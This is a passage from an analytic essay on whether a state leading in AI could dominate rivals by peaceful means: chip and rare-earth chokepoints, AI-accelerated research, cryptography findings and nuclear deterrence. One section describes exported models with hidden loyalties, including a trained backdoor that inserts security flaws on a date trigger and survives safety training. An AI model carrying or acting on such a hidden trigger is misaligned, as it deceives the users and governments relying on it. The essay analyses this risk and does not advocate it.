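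## How much power control of supply chains and infrastructure gives

A leader that can't persuade its rival may still be able to coerce it by controlling something it needs. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that every government can stop its own country's trade with another, and that the threat to do so is strongest when the stoppage would hurt the other country much more. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could buy tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgaria had no other buyer for so much of its crop.

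*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends Hirschman's idea from pairs of countries to networks. Most of the money and data that cross borders pass through a few hubs, because newcomers join whichever service everyone else already uses. One is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or bar others from using it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012 SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks, under European law and American pressure. This and sanctions on Iranian oil probably helped make Iran accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

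A government gains little from a hub it has no legal power over. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over data, but had no domestic institutions that could order them to cut off other countries.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change eventually. Both views may be right, but a decisive advantage has to last, so it matters a great deal whether the networks eventually change.

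The strength of a chokepoint depends mainly on the following:

- **Concentration.** ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. A country that refuses to sell wheat has much less power, because many others sell it.
- **Time to replace it.** In 2020 Britain told its phone companies to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They needed seven years even though other suppliers already existed.
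- **Cost to the side that uses it.** A government that stops exports loses sales, invites retaliation and teaches every other customer to look for alternatives.

### American controls on chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make essential machines, added restrictions of their own in 2023. The American government wanted to hold back China's AI and its armed forces, and didn't offer to lift its controls if China changed some policy, so the controls provide little evidence about whether a chokepoint can force a concession.

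The US has since loosened its export controls and then tightened them again. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Under a new rule, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026, Chinese companies need a licence even to rent large numbers of restricted chips in other countries.

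*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the controls. That is about a million chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so the gap suggests that servers travel through other countries. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price typical only of AI hardware.

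China responded by building its own chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may have helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, in a way subsidies never could. He is writing for investors, but his reasoning is sound, because a Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy a worse chip at home. The controls also cost the American side money. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule at $12.58 billion. After four years of controls, Chinese models are still only months behind.

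### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, days after Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals. Factories abroad soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. In a June deal with the United States, China agreed to speed up licences, and the United States then lifted restrictions it had just placed on chip-design software.

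China went much further in October 2025, after the United States extended its export blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Around a summit in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year, while the United States suspended its blacklist extension and cut some tariffs. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The April licences remain in force. China has also paused a ban on selling the United States gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China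 still bans sales to American military users.

This is the clearest recent example of a country using a chokepoint successfully. Within about seven months, China won concessions on tariffs and export controls from the United States, a richer country. But the concessions concerned trade, and most were suspensions that either side could end. The threat also didn't stop the United States from issuing its rule on rented chips ten days after China's latest extension.

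The American government has also begun to pay for a replacement for Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supply will be slow. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and used less of the metals. Over the next decade or so, the share of its rare earths that it bought from China fell from about 90% to about 60%.

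### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The official reason for the order, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), was that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards against misuse. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. The company said it would let federal authorities test future models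 before release.

The government was pressuring an American company, not a foreign state, but foreign customers suffered anyway, including those in allied countries, and they had no part in the negotiations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in a note to clients, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, that such controls may cover a business's internal tools and AI agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model.

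The order matters because it used a power that Farrell and Newman had found missing for the internet. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law because it controlled the mere use of a model. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) presents the lawyer Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. By October the rules for reviewing new models were still secret. One of the unknowns listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) is whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

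Eye on AI's *The Trump administration’s ban on Anthropic’s AI models is a licensing regime* describes panic in Europe about depending on American AI, and delight among Chinese developers of open models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarizes the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors. But the order covered only the newest models, so most customers could switch to older or rival ones. A longer and wider cut-off would do far more harm.

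### How AI could extend this leverage

Many countries already rely on American AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes the European Union's members as overwhelmingly dependent on large American companies for cloud services and the most capable models. As governments and hospitals hand more work to AI, losing access to it will become more like losing electricity. The provider, or a government with authority over it, may also be able to read what foreign ministries ask the models.

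Open-weight models limit this power. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A country that has downloaded one can keep using it after a cut-off, and would fall back by a few months of progress. But it needs enough computers to run the model, and many countries rent theirs from the same American companies. China, America's main rival, has its own models and data centres, so a cut-off would hurt it less than America's friends.

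A leader made rich by AI could also buy other countries' infrastructure. China's state grid company already owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippine power grid, and a Chinese shipping company controls the Greek port of Piraeus. Such ownership gives less power than it seems to, because the assets are on the host country's territory. The host government can block a sale, or seize the asset afterwards if it can find people to run it.

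Technical standards are a less visible source of power. Chatham House warns that customers can become locked in without noticing as they adopt one supplier's data formats and software interfaces. Each choice is convenient, but together they can make switching suppliers very expensive.

The most worrying possibility is that exported AI systems have hidden loyalties. A developer could train a model to usually serve its customers well but favour the developer's government in certain circumstances. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer who didn't know the trigger could easily miss such behaviour. No government is known to have exported a model like this, and discovery would ruin the exporter's business. But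 if a rival used such systems throughout its government and army, the exporter might gain more power over that rival than any trade embargo could provide.

Most of these actions would be compatible with a no-attack commitment:

| Action by the leader | Would it breach the commitment? |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing AI models or cloud services | No |
| Reading what foreign users send to an AI system | No, this is espionage |
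| Buying a port, power grid or company | No |
| Shutting down a foreign power grid that it owns | Probably not, unless equipment breaks |
| Setting technical standards that lock customers in | No |
| Planting a hidden loyalty in exported AI | Probably not, as with dormant malware |
| Using the hidden loyalty to slant advice or leak secrets | No |
| Using the hidden loyalty to sabotage equipment or weapons | Yes |

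Like financial sanctions, cutting off a service can do as much harm as a cyberattack without breaching a commitment not to attack with AI. If a leader suddenly withdrew the AI that ran a country's hospitals, patients could die, but the leader would only have stopped providing a service.

### Leverage against the leader

The United States also depends on other countries, because its AI companies need chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes with Dutch EUV machines. Davidson proposed in 2026 that "middle powers", such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European democracies, should use this dependence to bargain. They would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for access to its best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they could sell to China instead. Davidson accepts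 that this threat is far outside mainstream politics today.

He also suggests that allies host American data centres, invest in the leading AI companies and use American AI widely, so that the companies themselves would lose a lot from a cut-off. A more drastic version would give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Destroying them would break any no-attack commitment the allies had signed.

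The bargain would be hard to enforce. ASML's machines contain essential American parts, including the light source, so the United States could retaliate against the Dutch. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on American help to defend themselves. And the allies would have to act together even though each would have reason to seek a private deal. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually weaken Taiwan's position.

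If an ally stopped selling new chips, it would also take time to have an effect, because American companies could keep using the chips they already have. If AI could improve very quickly through better software alone, the United States might pull far ahead before it felt the shortage. Davidson recognises this, and thinks control of the supply chain would matter more once such a burst of progress was over.

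### Whether AI progress could outrun replacement

In all three cases, using a chokepoint gave its targets or customers a reason to look for substitutes. But if AI progresses fast enough, the leader might be too far ahead to catch before the substitutes are ready.

Suppose two countries start with equal computing power for AI. The leader then cuts the other off, and the target's computing power stops growing until it has built its own supply. If the leader's computing power doubles every d years and replacement takes R years, the leader ends up ahead by a factor of 2^(R/d):

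| Leader's doubling time | Lead if replacement takes 1 year | Lead if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 33,000 times |

Five years may be too short for the hardest items. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government let the company's export licence lapse in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but that it might not produce working chips until 2028 or 2030.

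The leader's final lead depends only on the ratio of the target's replacement time to the leader's doubling time. If AI made everything ten times faster in both countries, replacement would take six months instead of five years, but the doubling time would shrink just as much and the lead would be the same. AI increases the lead only if it speeds up the leader's growth more than the target's factory-building. This could easily happen at first, because the target would have weaker AI and chip plants take years to build. But the leader's computing power also comes from chip plants, so to double it every four months, the leader would need to build factories extraordinarily fast, and the target might learn to do the same. Gains from better software wouldn't face this limit, but they are easier to copy.

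The assumption that the target's computing power doesn't grow is even more doubtful. If it doubled every two years while the leader's doubled every year, the leader's advantage after five years would be less than sixfold instead of 32-fold. Smuggling, rented chips and domestic production have helped China keep adding computing power under American controls. The larger numbers in the table are realistic only if a leader's controls are much tighter than those the United States has managed so far.

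### Strong over dependent states, weak over a major rival

Control of chokepoints has so far brought few concessions on matters that a major power considers vital. China obtained trade concessions, and the United States didn't use its chip controls to demand anything. The Iranian nuclear deal comes closest to a vital concession, because it limited a programme that Iran's leaders valued highly. But Iran kept its government and part of the programme, and it expanded its uranium enrichment after the United States left the deal in 2018. A small country that ran its government and economy on one foreign company's AI might give up much more. China has its own models and a growing chip industry, so it could refuse, though refusing would hurt it considerably.

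This kind of control is also unlikely to be permanent. Replacing a chokepoint can take a decade or more, but countries usually manage it at least in part once they have felt the threat. To keep its control, the leader would have to become unassailable in the meantime or conceal the control, perhaps through hidden loyalties, so well that nobody looked for a replacement.

Control of supply counts as a non-military route because it works without force or the threat of force, except when it involves sabotage. It could still lead to war if the target chose to fight, as Japan did after the American oil embargo of 1941. Against a major rival, then, a chokepoint would probably not be decisive on its own. It is more useful for delaying the rival, because a leader that slows its rival's copying for a few years has a better chance of winning by growth or research.

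## What a lead in research and development is worth

A leader that slows its rivals by controlling their supplies could use the time to out-research them. Research is a more promising route than it used to be, because AI can help to build better AI, which can then work on batteries, medicines or missile defence. But a discovery gives a state no power over its rivals until somebody turns it into something useful. A research lead has to pass through five steps first:

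| Step | What takes time | Rough delay today |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Testing ideas on scarce chips | Hours to weeks for each experiment |
| Better AI | Training and testing a new model | Months |
| Discoveries in other fields | Laboratory work, unless a computer can check the answer | Days in some mathematics, years in biology |
| Working products | Prototypes, trials and official approval | Months for software, often several years for drugs |
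| Deployment at scale | Building factories and changing how people work | Years |

The COVID-19 vaccines took far longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna, drawing on many years of earlier research, settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took until December, when American regulators authorised the vaccine, and vaccine makers needed another year to reach about half of the world's people. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Some delays are a matter of choice, though. Russia approved its own vaccine that August, before large trials, and a government racing for dominance might take similar risks with other technologies.

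### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence concerns the first step. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) updates the organisation's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. In the original measurements, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

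*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI chooses experiments. It gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, with 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The experts and models proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert on each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so AI has improved more at reaching good answers quickly than at finding better ones.

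Neither study measures whether AI can pick problems worth solving, or how fast AI research as a whole is moving. Jaffe and Sherburn also used small problems with quick, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring rule on four of them, two models became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 model submissions they examined had a component new to the scientific literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the problems may not have required much originality.

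AI does worse when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with estimates based on METR's tests. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

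METR tried to measure the overall pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the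 acceleration is likely to last.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
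2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to her figure, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. If she is right, more than three-quarters of the gain in researchers' speed disappears before it reaches the second step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also predicts that overall progress will lag behind measures such as the amount of code the company's researchers write.

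### How months become years

If AI multiplies the pace of research by m, a lead of t months is worth m × t months of progress at the old pace. A six-month lead is then worth 18 months of such progress if m is 3, and five years if m is 10.

These figures assume that AI can speed up everything. Suppose instead that a share f of the work has to take as long as it always did, because cells grow at their own speed or a machine has to run for a year to show that it lasts. If the steps happen one after another, the lead is worth

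t / (f + (1 − f)/m)

The table gives the value of a six-month lead in months of ordinary progress:

| Share of the work that can't be sped up | m = 3 | m = 10 | No limit on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 60 | No limit |
| 10% | 15 | 32 | 60 |
| 25% | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 50% | 9 | 11 | 12 |

If faster thinking can't speed up half of the work, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the value of the lead. Cotra estimates that AI researchers who worked ten times as fast would make progress twice as fast, which implies that about 44% of the work is fixed. That share is probably lower in pure mathematics and much higher in drug development. A rich leader can reduce the delay by running many tests at once, and better AI may need fewer tests.

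The conversion also assumes that the follower stays six months behind on the calendar. If AI speeds up the follower just as much, the calendar lead shrinks, as in Kokotajlo's correction, and is still worth only six months of ordinary progress. The lead grows in value only if the leader speeds up more than the follower, or if something other than the pace of research, such as a shortage of chips, holds the follower back.

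Followers can also catch up while the leader is building factories. Suppose a new kind of plant takes three years to build and the follower learns the design six months after the leader. If both start building as soon as they have the design, the follower's plant opens six months after the leader's, so the leader has the product to itself for only those six months. The leader may have invented something better in the meantime, but it would have to build a plant for that too.

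### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some discoveries matter even if nothing is manufactured from them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They haven't named the affected methods and are keeping their techniques secret.

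Two companies and one government therefore learned, through peaceful research, about flaws in systems that the rest of the world relied on. The firms see no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency, which both breaks codes and protects American secrets, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A less open government could have told nobody and used the flaws to read its rivals' messages. A no-attack commitment would permit this espionage but forbid using the same flaws to break into a power grid and wreck it.

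The firms date both discoveries to "recent months", so neither firm can have been the only one to know for very long. Secret leads in cryptography used to last for years. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, four years before academics announced the same method. IBM's researchers knew of a powerful code-breaking technique by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not publish it until around 1990.

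Both firms are American, and both reported to the same government. Their near-simultaneous success shows that one company can't expect a long monopoly, but it is weaker evidence that a country can't. If Chinese laboratories are three to eight months behind, as comparisons of public models suggest, they could find the same weaknesses in the first half of 2027. The firms may also have helped them look in the right place by announcing that there was something to find.

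Fixing these weaknesses takes longer than finding them. Stronger encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, have existed since 2024, and the firms say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. But even though they have hurried, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards. Hospitals, banks and governments with older equipment will probably take longer. Whoever makes a discovery of this kind has an advantage until the victims replace the broken encryption, whether or not anyone else makes the same discovery.

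### Whether hoarding helps

Kokotajlo originally argued that a leader could extend its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. But a company that sells nothing in order to protect its secrets has only its investors' money to spend, while its competitors can spend their sales revenue on chips. If the AI industry doubled in size every year, a fixed fund would shrink to an eighth of its original size relative to the industry in three years.

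A leader can avoid much of this cost by selling answers while keeping the method secret, as search engines do. A state can also tax the whole economy to pay for research that it never publishes. It would have fewer secrets to protect than a coalition of rivals, which has to share its discoveries among many firms, any of which might leak them. Hoarding is therefore more plausible for a government than for a company.

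Secrecy cuts researchers off from outside criticism. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. A government that kept its new encryption or drugs secret would have fewer people looking for mistakes, and might rely on inventions that didn't work.

### What more intelligence can't do

A long lead might still be worth less than it seems, because greater intelligence barely helps with some problems. In some of these, each added element doubles the number of possibilities. If the only method is to check every possibility, a million times as much computing power handles just 20 more elements, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

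A better method can remove a barrier of this kind. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have never proved to be. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the flaws they found as weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, so some of those beliefs were apparently wrong or too optimistic. A state that relies on a rival being unable to solve a problem should want proof that the problem is hard, but it will rarely have it.

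Prediction has firmer limits. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a defender picks one of ten hiding places at random, a superintelligence that can't observe the choice has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it. Fearon's argument in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues relies on decoys, random choices of this kind, and the impossibility of realistically testing some military plans before using them.

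Jaffe and Sherburn found the same limit on a small scale. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. A crude method is to guess that the next score will equal the last. The best models had closed about half the gap in accuracy between that method and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030. Even the best possible prediction would have some error due to chance, because the same experiment gives a different score each time somebody runs it. AI may therefore replace many experiments with predictions, at least in fields with plenty of past results, but it will still have to run some.

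The need for coordination limits the last two steps, as Fearon argued about drone factories. Even with excellent advice from a superintelligence, the people involved might disagree about who should pay.

### Why research feeds the other routes and resists a ban

Even with these limits, research strengthens each of the other peaceful routes. Better robots would remove bottlenecks to growth. Better training methods would make AI more persuasive, and an invention that nobody else can make would be a new chokepoint. Research can also produce weapons, which the leader may develop without breaking a promise not to attack.

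States would find it very hard to forbid research that could aid an attack, because the same work can have peaceful uses. A model that designs proteins for a cancer drug can help design a toxin, and a model that tests encryption for flaws can help break it. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own work by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom they cite, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A rival could reasonably see the same work as preparation for attack, and both descriptions would be accurate. This overlap also makes it hard to guarantee what a leader's research is for.

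### Why a research lead is probably not decisive

A state can gain a lead in research without using force, but the lead takes nothing away from its rivals. A state five years behind in medicine and materials can still govern and defend itself. It would concede a vital interest only if it depended on the leader's inventions or feared them. If it depends on them, the leader can threaten to withhold them, but as with other chokepoints, this works less well against a large rival that can make do with inferior substitutes. If the rival concedes because it fears new weapons, the leader's advantage is no longer peaceful.

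The lead would also have to last. Among companies with similar models, leads seem to last months, and the fixed delays of factories and trials give a rival state time to respond. An intelligence explosion confined to one country could change this. If AI raised m to 10 or more at every step, and rivals neither sped up as much nor copied the results, a one-year lead could equal a decade of ordinary progress and still be growing. The doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic is a step in that direction, but it applies only to AI's performance on well-specified tasks. Nobody has measured a comparable acceleration in the later steps, where most of the delays are.

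## Whether a nuclear-armed state can be dominated without being attacked

All of the peaceful routes are weakest against a large rival that can refuse the leader's demands, and nuclear weapons make it much safer to refuse. Fearon's argument, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can do enormous harm to another country's people without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat the army first. Schelling thought this change mattered more than the size of the explosions. A country's safety from invasion therefore used to depend on how its soldiers, tanks and aircraft compared with its enemy's, and so on its population and wealth. Now it can depend on whether a few of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets.

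Fearon's example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. He argues that such a country would once have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a powerful ally. Nuclear weapons now protect North Korea without one. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this hasn't helped it make Kim Jong Un's government give up its own. North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

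Nuclear weapons may not be the only thing keeping North Korea safe. Its government had survived for more than half a century before it first tested one in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China, and Seoul was within range of its artillery. But North Korea does show that a very poor state can defy much richer ones for decades.

### What an arsenal protects

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. A state usually cares more about its own government and core territory than its rival does, so a nuclear arsenal protects those interests best.

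Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Even so, the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russians care about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

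Nuclear weapons protect a state's core interests much better than its lesser ones. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects them to keep deterring direct challenges to core interests, but notes that great powers also care about many other things. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons.

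If an arsenal doesn't reliably deter airstrikes, it is unlikely to deter an export ban. A threat to destroy American cities unless the United States sold more chips would not be believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The threat becomes more believable if economic pressure endangers the survival of the nuclear-armed state. But if the country leading in AI applies pressure slowly, nuclear war may never look like the better choice.

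### A shield against retaliation

A leader could try to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent by building defences good enough to make retaliation harmless. This would not breach a no-attack commitment, because interceptors could be used only against missiles already fired. But a rival that could no longer threaten the leader's cities would have nothing to bid in Fearon's auction and would find even a trade embargo harder to resist.

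The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty not to build nationwide missile defences, but the United States withdrew in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, now called Golden Dome.

The defences would have to be extraordinarily good. If they stop each warhead independently with probability p, the chance of stopping all N warheads is p^N. The table gives this chance for three sizes of attack. The first two are roughly the size of the North Korean and Chinese arsenals in 2025, and the third is somewhat smaller than Russia's deployed long-range force.

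| Share of warheads stopped | 50 fired | 600 fired | 1,500 fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 55% | 22% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 94% | 86% |

Real failures would not be independent, since one software fault could let through a whole salvo. The existing American homeland missile defense system has 44 ground-based interceptors and was designed mainly to counter North Korea. It has hit its target in a little over half of its tests since 1999, and those tests were planned in advance.

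Keeping a promise not to attack makes missile defense harder, because the shield must stop the whole arsenal rather than only the missiles that survive a first strike. If a first strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would be left, and a shield with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would have a 74% chance of stopping them all. Without the first strike, the same shield would have almost no chance of stopping all 600.

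### Whether AI could make a shield affordable

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that missile defences have failed so far mainly because of their cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will lose a spending race. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, test analysis and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If this cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would win the race. It could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, an idea the United States abandoned after the Cold War as too expensive.

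Pimpale's figures don't quite support this conclusion. He predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. Research and administration account for about half of spending at one rocket company whose accounts he examines and 70% at another, so eliminating those costs entirely would make the product only two to three times cheaper. AI could also save some engineering work in manufacturing, and Pimpale expects bigger savings in defence, where regulation and security clearances add to costs. Even so, a hundredfold fall looks very optimistic.

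However, a state whose economy had far outgrown its rival's might not need cheap interceptors. If its economy were 25 times as large, it could spend ten dollars on missile defense for every dollar its rival spent on missiles and still use a smaller share of its output. Economic growth could therefore weaken the nuclear protection that Fearon's argument relies on, but only if money can buy a missile defense that works.

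### Why money might not be enough

Fearon's main objections would apply even if interceptors were free. Nobody can test a national shield against a full-scale attack by an enemy doing its best to defeat it. The shield would have thousands of components and operators that could fail, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the shield's chance of success.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which examines whether AI could find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Geist argues that combining data from huge numbers of sensors into one reliable picture may be impossible for any computer, because too much information is missing and the problem is too complex. The enemy can make this harder with decoys. Fearon thinks the obstacles to a perfect missile defense are even greater, because missiles can also change course unpredictably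 in flight.

A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, perhaps by the same routes as illegal drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Pimpale doesn't discuss smuggled bombs, which cheaper interceptors wouldn't stop.

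Smuggling would be extremely dangerous, since a bomb could go off by accident or be stolen. It would also raise the same question as dormant malware, because a state that had promised not to attack might claim that planting a bomb as a deterrent didn't break its promise, though few governments would accept that.

A leader could also use AI to track its rival's nuclear submarines, which counts as espionage rather than an attack. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, lasers that can detect them at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy replies that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, that seawater blocks most signals, and that a decoy can play a recording of a submarine. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so the leader would have to find every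 submarine at the same time. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia. Finding submarines would also give the leader power only if its rival feared that it would sink them, so this route would still depend on the threat of force.

### Whether rivals could adapt in time

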